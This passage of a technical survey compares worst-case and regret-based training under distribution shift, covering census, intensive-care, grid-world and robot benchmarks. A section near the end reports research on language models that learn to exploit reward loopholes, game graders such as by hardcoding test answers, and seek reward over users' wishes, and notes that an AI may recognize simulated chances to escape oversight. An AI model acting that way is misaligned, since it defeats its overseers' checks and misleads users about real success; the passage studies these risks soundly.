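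In practice nobody knows the densities *p* and *q*, so the method trains a second classifier to predict whether an input came from the training data or the target. With equal amounts of data from each, it weights every training example by the estimated probability that it came from the target, and every target example by the estimated probability that it came from training. The method also needs outcomes from the target, so it can diagnose a failure but can't predict one before deployment.

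Namkoong matches each step to a remedy. If the first step is large, the training data contain the difficult inputs but too few of them, and reweighting may help. If the middle step is large, the designer needs new outcome data or additional features. If the last step is large, the target has new kinds of input, and the designer should collect and label examples of them.

### What WhyShift found

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to tables of US census and traffic data. They looked at 169 pairs of training and target places where accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. They summarize the shift as mainly conditional in 80% of the pairs, but their detailed count is a little higher. Conditional shift caused more than half of the drop in 87% of the pairs and more than 60% of it in 70%. Because they selected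 pairs with large drops, these figures describe serious failures, not shifts in general.

They then compared 22 methods, including CVaR, chi-square balls and group DRO, on seven shifts, with 200 settings per method for each pair. None was consistently better. The worst-case methods were competitive on three of the seven shifts and did poorly on the others. Tree-based models had good accuracy on six of the seven, but they lost about as much accuracy as other models when the place changed, so they may simply have started higher.

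The comparison put worst-case training at a disadvantage in two ways. The worst-case methods used neural networks, which often do worse than tree-based models on tabular data. For the census tasks, the groups in group DRO were men and women, although most of the shifts were between states. Changing the proportions of men and women in the Californian data is unlikely to make it resemble data from Puerto Rico.

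### Why a conditional shift defeats reweighting

Suppose 80% of Californians with a certain age, education and occupation earn more than $50,000, but only 40% of Puerto Ricans with the same profile do. An adversary that reweights only inputs can make this profile more common in the Californian training data, but 80% of the people who fit it will still be high earners. The trained model will still predict a high income for this profile and will be wrong for 60% of the Puerto Ricans who fit it.

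An adversary that reweights input-outcome pairs has more freedom. If it can make any case up to three times as common, it can raise the share of low earners within the profile from 20% to 60%, which matches Puerto Rico. But it can also remove the low earners entirely, so the share of high earners could be anything from 40% to 100%. With logarithmic loss, the safest prediction over that range is 50%. Worst-case training therefore makes the model uncertain in both California and Puerto Rico, but it doesn't teach the model that the answer in Puerto Rico is usually no, because the Californian data don't contain that fact.

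Whether a shift counts as conditional depends on which features the data record. Liu and colleagues found that the shift between California and Puerto Rico was largest among educated people in fields such as management and teaching, and guessed that language mattered. When they added English proficiency to the data, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The new feature improved results in Puerto Rico for all 22 methods but made no significant difference in South Dakota.

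### When accuracy in training conditions predicts accuracy elsewhere

Researchers who plot many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data often find that the points lie close to a straight line, a pattern they call "accuracy on the line". Where it holds, the most dependable way to improve accuracy on shifted data is to improve accuracy on familiar data. A robust training method is worth using in its own right only if its models lie above the line, meaning that they are more accurate on shifted data than is typical of models with the same accuracy on familiar data.

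Liu and colleagues measured how well the pattern holds for tabular data. In the table, R² is the share of variation in target accuracy that a straight line explains, across all methods and settings.

| Prediction | Training → target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
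| Taxi journey time | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income | California → South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Accident severity | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |

The line fits well in the two cases where the inputs caused most of the drop, one of which Liu and colleagues constructed by resampling people by age. It fits the others much less well. But the share of conditional shift doesn't determine the fit, since the taxi data have the largest share and the accident data one of the smallest.

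This may explain why the pattern is so common in image recognition. People label a photograph by looking at it, so the pixels usually contain the information a model needs. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* observes that the same function can correctly label every style of image. Census tables, by contrast, leave out much of what determines a person's income.

Models with higher accuracy on familiar data can even have lower accuracy after a shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found this reversal in networks trained on coloured digits, where the colour predicted the label in training and some labels were incorrect. It appeared when the networks fitted all the training data, including the incorrect labels. Without the incorrect labels, or with early stopping, higher accuracy on familiar data again went with higher accuracy after the shift. A designer may not notice a reversal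 in time, because *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new data fail when groups carry strong spurious correlations.

### Broader data as an alternative

Namkoong argues that larger training sets have made image recognition on ImageNet more robust, while changes to the training algorithm haven't. Extra data help most if they include the kind of variation the model will encounter in deployment. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that several methods did badly on coloured digits when the link between colour and label was reversed in the test. Adding a training environment with the reversed link nearly closed the gap in performance between the worst environment and the typical one, whereas adding another with the usual link left a large gap.

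Small amounts of well-chosen data can also help. Liu and colleagues added data on 250 people from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data. This helped more when all 250 came from the occupations and age groups where the relation had changed most than when they were chosen at random. Using target data to choose settings also improved both the worst-case methods and the tree-based ones.

When nobody can collect target data in advance, a pretrained language model's general knowledge may partly make up for the missing data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses such a model to convert census records into embeddings. The model may have learned about differences between places that the census table doesn't include.

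### Sets that match the shift

Defenders of worst-case training can reply that these benchmarks test shifts outside the set the training covers. Koh and colleagues say that group DRO was designed for known groups and that they applied it to new domains for completeness. No mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons contains sketches, so DomainBed doesn't refute the claim that worst-case training protects against the shifts in its set, though it does count against the hope that the protection extends to other shifts.

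The reply is only useful if a designer can find a matching set before deployment. Intensive care is the best example. *DISCERN* (2026) cites studies in which tests within one hospital overestimated how well models would perform elsewhere, partly because the models had learned features specific to that hospital. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) used records of 400,000 patients from nine databases on three continents. Its method, like REx, trains models to handle larger versions of the differences between the training sites.

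For a linear model, preparing for the worst case over such shifts means minimizing

$$\sum_{e}\left[\sum_{i\in e}(y_i-x_i\beta)^2+(\gamma-1)\,n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}\right]$$

where *e* runs over the training databases, $n_e$ is the number of observations in each, and $\bar r_e$ is the model's average error there, counting overestimates and underestimates with opposite signs. The constant γ sets how much larger the new shifts may be, and γ = 1 gives average-loss training. Suppose one model has a mean squared error of 1.00 but is on average 0.2 too high in one of two equally large databases and 0.2 too low in the other. A second model has a mean squared error of 1.05 and no such bias. With γ = 1 the first model wins. With γ = 4 its score is 1.00 + 3 × 0.04 = 1.12, so the second wins.

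Londschien and colleagues also applied the penalty to tree-based models, for which the theory offers almost no guarantees. When these models predicted creatinine, a measure of kidney function, a suitable γ reduced their squared error by about 1% for four of the new databases and about 3% for a children's hospital in China, whose patients differed most from those in training. For some databases, these gains were large enough that a model trained only on local data needed about twice as many patients to match the improved model as to match the unimproved one.

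Part of the gain depends on choosing γ with hindsight, but in practice γ has to be chosen in advance. Choosing it by holding out one training database at a time usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most unusual hospitals. For the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 of its own patients did as well as the best model trained elsewhere, so worst-case training was most useful there only while the hospital had almost no records of its own.

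*FAST-CAD* (2025), which diagnoses strokes from video and sound, also uses group DRO, combined with training that hides the source of the data from the model. Under new conditions, with 860 people recorded at home on ordinary cameras, its AUC fell by 7.4%, the smallest drop among the methods compared. Because the two methods were used together, it is hard to tell how much group DRO contributed.

### Evidence that would settle the question

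A decisive test needs many sites with a known history, and the intensive care data come close to providing them. Researchers would fix the ambiguity set and its size using the training sites alone, publish both, and only then open the records of perhaps 50 new sites. With that many sites, they could report the whole distribution of results instead of an average that a few sites dominate. Splitting each site's drop into its covariate and conditional parts would show whether the set had contained the shift that occurred. If training helps because the set matches the shift, there should be gains at the sites whose shifts were in the set and little or no gain at the rest. Equal results in both groups would suggest that the set had nothing to do with any gains.

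Every method should use the same base model, since results differ more between trees and neural networks than between ambiguity sets. The test should also include sites where ordinary models keep working. Koh and colleagues left such datasets out of WILDS, so their benchmark can't show how much worse protected models perform when protection is unnecessary. Pretrained models need a further check because pretraining may already have exposed them to the supposedly new conditions, as *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns.

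A hospital group deciding how to spend its money would learn most from a comparison between worst-case training and data collection. One team would get a fixed budget to design and tune a worst-case method, and another would spend the same amount on records from a few more hospitals or on measuring a missing feature. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best method on one benchmark can do badly on another, and advise choosing the method that does best on the benchmark most similar to the task at hand. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the comparison in other fields before drawing a general rule from it.

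## Whether to minimize worst-case loss or worst-case regret

Some cases are hard for every model. If a clinic's scanner produces blurry films, even the best classifier will make many mistakes there, and an adversary that maximizes loss will keep choosing that clinic after training has nothing left to gain from it. An alternative is to have the adversary maximize regret, which subtracts the lowest loss that any available model could reach on the same distribution:

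$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)]-\min_{\theta'}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta')]\right\}$$

Suppose the lowest achievable error rate is 20% at the clinic with blurry films and 2% at a clinic with sharp ones. Classifier A makes errors on 21% of the blurry films and 8% of the sharp ones, and classifier B on 23% and 3%. A has the lower worst-case loss, at 21% compared with 23%. But A's regrets are 1 and 6 points and B's are 3 and 1, so B has the lower worst-case regret. Choosing A to minimize worst-case loss means accepting five more errors per hundred sharp films to avoid two per hundred blurry ones.

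### Two examples that point in opposite directions

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example of the problem. A model must estimate the mean of a distribution, and its loss is the squared distance between its estimate and each value drawn. One distribution always gives 0.1. The other gives 0 or 1 with equal chance, so its mean is 0.5. The model can choose only 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate.

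| Estimate | Loss, no noise | Loss, noisy | Worst-case loss | Regret, no noise | Regret, noisy | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Minimizing worst-case loss selects the estimate 0.6 over 0.3, even though 0.3 is within 0.2 of both means and 0.6 is 0.5 away from one of them. Noise alone adds 0.25 to every loss on the noisy distribution, so that distribution is the worst case for both estimates, and their losses on the other distribution don't affect the choice.

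Letting the model choose any number as its estimate doesn't fix this. Minimizing worst-case loss would give 0.5, the noisy mean, without taking the noiseless distribution into account. Minimizing worst-case regret would give 0.3, halfway between the two means.

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example, with three models and two distributions, in which the loss criterion chooses a better model than the regret criterion. The table uses 0.01 for a quantity they leave as an arbitrary small number.

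| Model | Loss on distribution 1 | Loss on distribution 2 | Worst-case loss | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimizing worst-case regret selects Y, because Y's largest regret is 0.01 lower than Z's. But Z is almost as good as Y on distribution 1 and far better on distribution 2, so Z, which minimizes worst-case loss, is the more sensible choice.

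Model X causes the problem. Because X has zero loss on distribution 1, Y and Z both have regret of about 0.5 there, so their worst-case regrets don't reflect Z's advantage on distribution 2. Without X, the worst-case regrets would be 0.50 for Y and 0.01 for Z, and both criteria would select Z. A model that neither criterion would select can therefore change which of the others has the lowest worst-case regret. Agarwal and Zhang suggest this could happen in practice if the best model differs greatly between distributions, perhaps because of overfitting.

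There is also an ethical argument for using loss. Patients at the blurry clinic suffer from the classifier's errors whether or not a better classifier exists. Regret there is only 3 points, but 23% of the diagnoses are still wrong. Regret is a good guide to what training can improve, but a hospital deciding whether to use the classifier needs to know the loss. If the loss is high and the regret is low, a better scanner would probably help more than further training.

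### How much data each objective needs

Regret can also be easier to estimate. Agarwal and Zhang consider a set of distributions under which no case is more than *B* times as common as in the training data. They prove that with *n* training examples, the trained model's worst-case regret is, with high probability, within about $B/\sqrt{n}$ of the lowest possible, ignoring constants and the complexity of the models and the set. For squared loss and a convex class of models, the bound shrinks to about $B/n$. With *B* = 10 and 10,000 examples, the two bounds are about 0.1 and 0.001.

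The faster rate isn't available for worst-case loss, where Agarwal and Zhang prove that the gap can't be guaranteed to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, even for squared loss. But the regret bound is useful only if some model has low regret on every distribution in the set. If the ten clinics need ten different classifiers, the lowest worst-case regret may be large.

### Calibration coefficients

To use regret with labelled groups, a designer can subtract a constant from each group's loss before comparing them. Słowik and Bottou call these constants calibration coefficients and write the objective as

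$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P\in\mathcal{Q}}\left\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta)]-r_P\right\}$$

If $r_P$ is the lowest loss that any model can reach on *P*, this is worst-case regret. Słowik and Bottou describe that choice as simple but computationally demanding, since the designer has to train a separate model for each group to find the coefficients. The training algorithm then hardly changes, except that the group weights depend on how far each group's loss is above its coefficient instead of on the loss itself.

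Their example shows why the coefficients matter. On a task with a majority and a minority group, a linear classifier trained on average loss is right for 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. With worst-case training, it is right for 83% and 82%. That would be a reasonable compromise if a classifier trained only on the minority could reach 95% on that group. If it could reach only 84%, worst-case training would lower the majority's accuracy by 14 points while leaving the minority only 2 points below its best, and calibrated training would restore some of the majority's accuracy.

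Coefficients can serve other purposes. The group-size adjustment that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds is in effect a negative coefficient for small groups, which allows for the accuracy they lose between training and testing. Słowik and Bottou also mention using coefficients to favour a group that might otherwise stop using the system. They warn that setting the coefficients correctly is difficult and depends on the application.

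A large network can reach a training loss near zero on each group, so subtracting each group's lowest training loss changes little, and regret is almost the same as loss. The designer has to estimate each group's lowest achievable loss on held-out data instead, which is hard for small groups.

The same thing happens if the adversary can choose individual examples. It could choose only films with wrong labels, and a flexible enough model could learn those labels. The lowest achievable loss would then be near zero, so subtracting it to get regret would barely change the result. Regret therefore removes noise only when the ambiguity set forces the adversary to include the rest of a group along with its noisy cases.

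### Agents that learn the wrong goal

For an agent that acts over many steps, a low return corresponds to a high loss. The return is the total reward the agent collects, usually with later rewards counting for less. Regret is the best achievable return minus the agent's return. In this field, a level is one configuration of the environment, such as a maze with the walls, mouse and cheese in particular positions, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

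If walls completely surround the cheese, every policy has a return of zero in that maze. An adversary that minimizes return can always choose it, so every policy has a worst-case return of zero, and the objective can't distinguish a mouse that looks for cheese from one that runs to the top-left corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue more generally that optimizing worst-case return can still produce the wrong goal if even the best policy does badly in some levels. Regret is zero in the sealed maze, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing it.

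Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what happens when a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, rewards nearly the same behaviour in training as the true goal. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than some amount *C*. Distinguishing levels make up a small share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels.

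Their theorem about training on a fixed distribution assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and loses more than β*C* of the true return there. The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy goal. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α = 1%, β = 90% and *C* = 0.5, it loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 in deployment.

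The theorem about regret is more favourable. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also achieves a return within ε of the best possible in deployment, whatever mixture of levels deployment contains. This is because the policy can see the whole level, so a single policy could in principle be optimal in every level, which makes the minimum worst-case regret zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in each level, and so in any mixture of them.

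The two theorems use the same ε, but coming within ε of the best return in every level is much harder than doing so on average, so an algorithm that can do the second may not be able to do the first. The theorem about average return also proves only that a bad policy can be nearly optimal. Experiments are needed to find out whether an algorithm can come within ε in every level, and how often training on average return finds a bad policy.

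### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three simple maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training between one in 100,000 and one in ten, and also tried zero and 100%. They tested each agent on distinguishing levels. The last column of the table shows roughly how large the share had to be for training on a fixed distribution to produce the intended behaviour.

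| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | The cheese is somewhere else | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | The cheese and dish are apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | There are 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

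Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and on the proxy goal, so they had learned to pursue the wrong goal competently. The required share depends on the game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a different game where 2% was enough.

They compared this with two adversaries that look for high regret. Robust prioritized level replay draws levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest estimates in a buffer. The agent trains only on levels in the buffer. When it fails a rare distinguishing level, that level stays in the buffer and the agent trains on it repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small random edits to levels in the buffer, so it can fill the buffer with variations on a useful level.

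In Cheese in the Corner, every version of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, whereas training on a fixed distribution required 10%. Some versions needed far fewer, and ACCEL with exact regret worked well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated exact regret by solving each maze with a separate algorithm, which a designer could rarely do for a realistic task.

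In experiments without exact regret, the best possible return in a level was estimated as the highest return the agent had ever achieved there. This failed badly in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than training on a fixed distribution. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. If it still opens one, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is two chests. In a level with ten chests and three keys, an agent that usually opens two chests but once opened three has an estimated regret of one. The adversary will therefore select the ten-chest level over the three-chest level, but the ten-chest level can't teach the agent to stop collecting keys.

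Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the estimate was least reliable where chests were rare, because the agent seldom got a high return there by chance. ACCEL's edits seem to have made this worse by letting ACCEL follow the biased estimates further. This is a serious flaw in the method because the estimate is likely to be too low exactly where the agent has never behaved as intended.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues are optimistic about more capable systems, since these should also make more capable adversaries. Better adversaries would help to find the rare levels, but they wouldn't necessarily estimate the best achievable return accurately. On a task that nobody has ever done well, the best result so far is a poor estimate of the best possible one.

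### When regret can't fall any further

Regret-based training can also fail when the regret estimates are perfect. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem called regret stagnation, in which the adversary keeps choosing levels from which the agent can learn nothing more.

Their example uses two T-shaped mazes that look the same to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the reward is 1 for the correct side and −1 for the wrong one. The agent can do no better than choose at random, which gives an average return of 0. The best return in each maze is 1, so the regret is 1 in both. The example also includes ordinary mazes, where the reward is at most 0.9, so regret can't exceed 0.9. The adversary therefore ends up showing the agent only the T-mazes.

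An agent that can solve every ordinary maze and an agent that can solve none both have a worst-case regret of 1, so they score equally under this objective. This is the same problem as in the blurry clinic example. Regret removes the part of a loss that no model could avoid on a given distribution, but here it compares the agent with a policy that knows which T-maze it is in, which no available policy can know. The theorem that favours regret avoids this problem by assuming that the policy sees the whole level. For agents with a partial view, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker bound that allows for the regret no policy can remove.

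Beukman and colleagues solve this problem with ReMiDi, an algorithm that works in rounds. It first trains the agent against the usual regret-maximizing adversary. It then freezes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary chose, removes those levels, and runs the game again on the rest. Each round keeps the regret bound from earlier rounds and can lower but not raise the worst-case regret on the remaining levels.

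One test of ReMiDi used a game with 64 levers, only one of which gives a reward. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct, and in others it has to guess, with ten times as much at stake. Ordinary regret-based training spent nearly all its time on the guessing levels. The resulting agent guessed about as well as possible but behaved almost randomly when the answer was visible. The agent trained with ReMiDi guessed equally well and always pulled the correct lever when it was visible.

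Results were similar for simulated robots. In some levels the robot had to walk with disturbed controls, and in others it had to perform an arbitrary action with no information about which one. The table gives the walking scores after training, measured without disturbance.

| Robot | Adversary minimizes return | Adversary maximizes regret | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −49 | −50 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −16 | −19 | 321 |
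| Hopper | 86 | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 148 | 126 | 344 |

In these tests, maximizing regret was no better than minimizing return. But Beukman and colleagues designed the tests to contain regret that no agent could remove, and they acknowledge that such regret had caused little trouble in many earlier benchmarks. Either a single policy could do well in every level, or the regret estimates were too rough for the adversary to settle on levels with irremovable regret. They expect stagnation to matter more as estimates improve and environments become more complex.

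ReMiDi also requires information about which situations can arise in which levels. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this for their games, but suggest learning a model of it because designers usually can't. Other researchers have proposed choosing levels by how much the agent can still learn from them. This approach addresses stagnation more directly, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied whether it prevents goal misgeneralization.

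### What the guarantee assumes about training

The regret guarantee covers only the levels that training can produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train in distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, though not that the designer knows the proxy goal or can recognize such levels. In their main experiments, ACCEL's edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so if the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, regret-based training had none to amplify. When they allowed edits that could move the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

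Regret helps the adversary find a rare level within the space it searches, but the designer still decides what can vary in that space, which is another form of the problem of choosing an ambiguity set. Moving the cheese is easy, but simulating a convincing opportunity for an advanced AI system to act without oversight is much harder, because the system may recognize the simulation. If no distinguishing level is available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest other approaches, such as an agent that asks an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

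They also assume that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels. Suppose one maze in a thousand has a faulty tile that gives a reward every time the mouse steps on it. A mouse that goes straight to the cheese gets a reward of 1 when it could have gotten 50, so its regret in that maze is 49. An adversary with accurate regret estimates will fill its buffer with such mazes and train the mouse to keep stepping on the tile. Under a fixed distribution, the mouse would see the fault only once in a thousand levels, so searching for high regret can make a reward error more harmful.

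Such errors in the reward are a realistic concern. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models trained by reinforcement learning in four environments with deliberate loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in unusual situations, and propose that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain in those situations.

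### Could varied training teach agents to seek reward?

Even if the reward is perfectly reliable, an agent could learn to seek the reward itself. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines reward-seeking as actively reasoning about what would lead to high reward and acting on it. Reward-hacking means getting high reward through actions that the designers didn't intend. A model can seek reward without hacking it, for example if it considers passing a programming test by hardcoding the answers but decides against it because a grader would probably notice.

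As long as this model predicts the grader correctly, it earns full reward in every level the adversary can generate, so minimizing regret can't correct it. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, reward-seeking is a proxy goal with no distinguishing levels, because the reward matches the true goal throughout training. The two goals would diverge only in deployment, where there may be no grader, or the model may believe that the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. This doesn't contradict their theorem, which doesn't cover situations without the training reward.

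Varied training may even encourage reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simple mathematical model. In each attempt at a task, the AI system either reasons about reward or uses a task-specific skill, and it improves at whichever approach it uses. With only one environment, the system can come to favor the task-specific skill if it learns that skill quickly. With many environments, practice at reasoning about reward in one can also help in the others, while a task-specific skill may not transfer.

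In the simulations, greater diversity made reward-seeking more likely to take over, and enough diversity could make up for a very low initial tendency to seek reward. This result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and that it transfers between environments at least as well as specific skills do. *Physics of RL* calls some of its other assumptions unrealistic, including that improving at a task directly doesn't help the system when it reasons about reward.

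*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers can use it to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The team reports that experiments with several models and training pipelines supported the framework.

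A link between variety and reward-seeking would matter for regret-based training, because generating new levels makes training more varied. The variety that stops a mouse from learning "go to the corner" could increase the chance that a more capable system learns "do whatever the grader rewards". But regret-based training can also reduce variety, as when the adversary gets stuck on two T-mazes. *Physics of RL* predicts that reward-seeking depends on how well the reasoning transfers, as well as on the number of environments.

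There is some evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure this by giving a model documents that describe what its grader wants and what someone else, such as its users, wants, then checking which side the model's behaviour moves towards. Apollo Research reports that the average shift towards the grader was 33% in an unmodified open-weight model and 86% in a version trained to hack its rewards.

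The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Both experiments compare models with different amounts or kinds of reinforcement learning, so they don't isolate the effect of variety. The maze experiments can't settle the question either, because an agent that has learned only to move around a grid has no concept of a grader to please.

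## What worst-case training costs and who bears the cost

Worst-case training often helps one group at the expense of another. Suppose a service makes one prediction for each of its 10,000 users, 5% of whom belong to a minority. Switching from average-loss to worst-case training would lower the minority's error rate from 40% to 12% but raise the majority's from 3% to 6%.

| Training | Errors for 500 minority users | Errors for 9,500 majority users | Total |
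|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss | 200 | 285 | 485 |
| Worst-case | 60 | 570 | 630 |

Each minority user gains far more than each majority user loses, but there are 19 times as many majority users, so total errors rise by 30%. If the minority's share in deployment is *s*, the overall error rate changes by 0.03(1 − *s*) − 0.28*s*. Worst-case training therefore reduces total errors only if *s* is greater than 0.03/0.31, or about 9.7%.

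Below 9.7%, the change causes more errors than it prevents, so something other than the number of errors has to justify it. It prevents 140 minority errors and causes 285 majority errors, which reduces total harm if a minority error does more than about 2.04 times as much harm as a majority error. Counting errors at one moment also omits the feedback loop in which badly served users leave and later models serve their group even worse.

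The drop of 1.45 percentage points in overall accuracy in this example is realistic, since group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points in the main comparison by Sagawa and colleagues.

### More data for the same precision

Worst-case training can also need more data. Duchi and Namkoong studied how quickly the trained model's worst-case loss approaches the lowest possible one as the number of examples *n* grows. For the Cressie-Read divergences with exponent *k* > 1, the gap shrinks about as fast as

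$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1},$$

ignoring a logarithmic factor. For a given radius, a smaller *k* means a wider ambiguity set, and below *k* = 2 the rate gets worse:

| Exponent *k* | Data needed to halve the gap | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 100,000 times |

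The slowdown occurs because the worst-case loss depends on the average of the excess losses, each raised to the power $k_*$. A few very large losses can dominate this average, and a modest sample may contain none of them. Duchi and Namkoong prove that no other method can guarantee a much better rate for the least favourable data. But if the worst-case loss varies smoothly with the model's parameters, the estimated parameters eventually converge at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

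Even at the usual rate, estimates are noisier for small groups. In the invented service, the 12% error rate measured on 500 minority users has a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with 0.2 points for the majority's 6%, so the designer has a less precise estimate for the group that most needs protection.

### Outliers that absorb the adversary's weight

A mislabelled example tends to have a high loss, so an adversary that reweights individual examples gives it a lot of weight. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested how much this harms training, using 5,049 training cases from COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. CVaR and chi-square training were less accurate than average-loss training, both overall and for the worst of four groups defined by race or sex. Their accuracy also swung from one pass through the data to the next.

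The researchers then removed 1,000 training cases over five rounds, each time training an ordinary model and dropping the 200 cases with the highest losses. On the remaining cases, both worst-case methods became stable and accurate. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, the problems came back, although average-loss training did hardly any worse.

The test with flipped labels gives clearer evidence than the first test. Dropping the cases with the highest losses also removes people whose outcomes were recorded correctly but were hard to predict, so the improvement in the first test doesn't prove that the removed cases were errors.

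The remedy that Zhai and colleagues propose, also called DORO, assumes that up to a fraction ε of the training data is contaminated. It minimizes

$$\min_{P'}\left\{\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}(P')}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ :\ P_{\text{train}}=(1-\varepsilon)P'+\varepsilon\tilde P'\right\}$$

where $\tilde P'$ can be any distribution. In practice, the algorithm sorts each batch by loss, ignores the highest fraction ε, and lets the adversary reweight the rest. Take the earlier ten losses (eight of 0.1, one of 1.0 and one of 3.0). The CVaR at α = 0.2 was 2.0. With ε = 0.1, DORO ignores the loss of 3.0, and the CVaR of the other nine is 0.6.

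Discarding the example with the loss of 3.0 is a great improvement if its label was wrong, but if the example came from a member of a very small minority, the method has discarded someone it was supposed to protect. Neither the adversary nor DORO can distinguish these cases from the loss alone.

In theory, too, CVaR handles outliers better than chi-square balls do. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the loss has a bounded fourth moment, contaminating a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data adds at most about $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ to the worst-case loss for CVaR and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ for a chi-square ball, ignoring constants. No method can guarantee better rates than these. With 1% contamination, the two bounds are about 0.03 and 0.32.

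They tested DORO on COMPAS and two larger datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Average-loss training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% (69.3%) | 68.2% (68.5%) | 69.1% (69.4%) |
| CelebA | 53.9% (95.0%) | 66.4% (82.8%) | 72.2% (92.9%) |
| CivilComments | 64.6% (92.0%) | 63.9% (89.1%) | 68.0% (90.5%) |

On CelebA, plain CVaR training lowered average accuracy by 12 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 12. CVaR training with DORO raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points and lowered average accuracy by only 2. On CivilComments, plain CVaR training lowered average accuracy by 3 points without helping the worst group. Adding DORO to chi-square training on CelebA helped less, raising worst-group accuracy by only 0.6 points and lowering average accuracy by 1.7.

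These gains depend on stopping training at the right moment. Over a CelebA training run, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points with average-loss training, 21 with CVaR and 17 when DORO was added to CVaR. Zhai and colleagues chose when to stop using group labels in the validation data, and they found no satisfactory way to choose without those labels. A designer with no group labels couldn't have selected these models, so the results are weaker evidence that the methods help hidden minorities.

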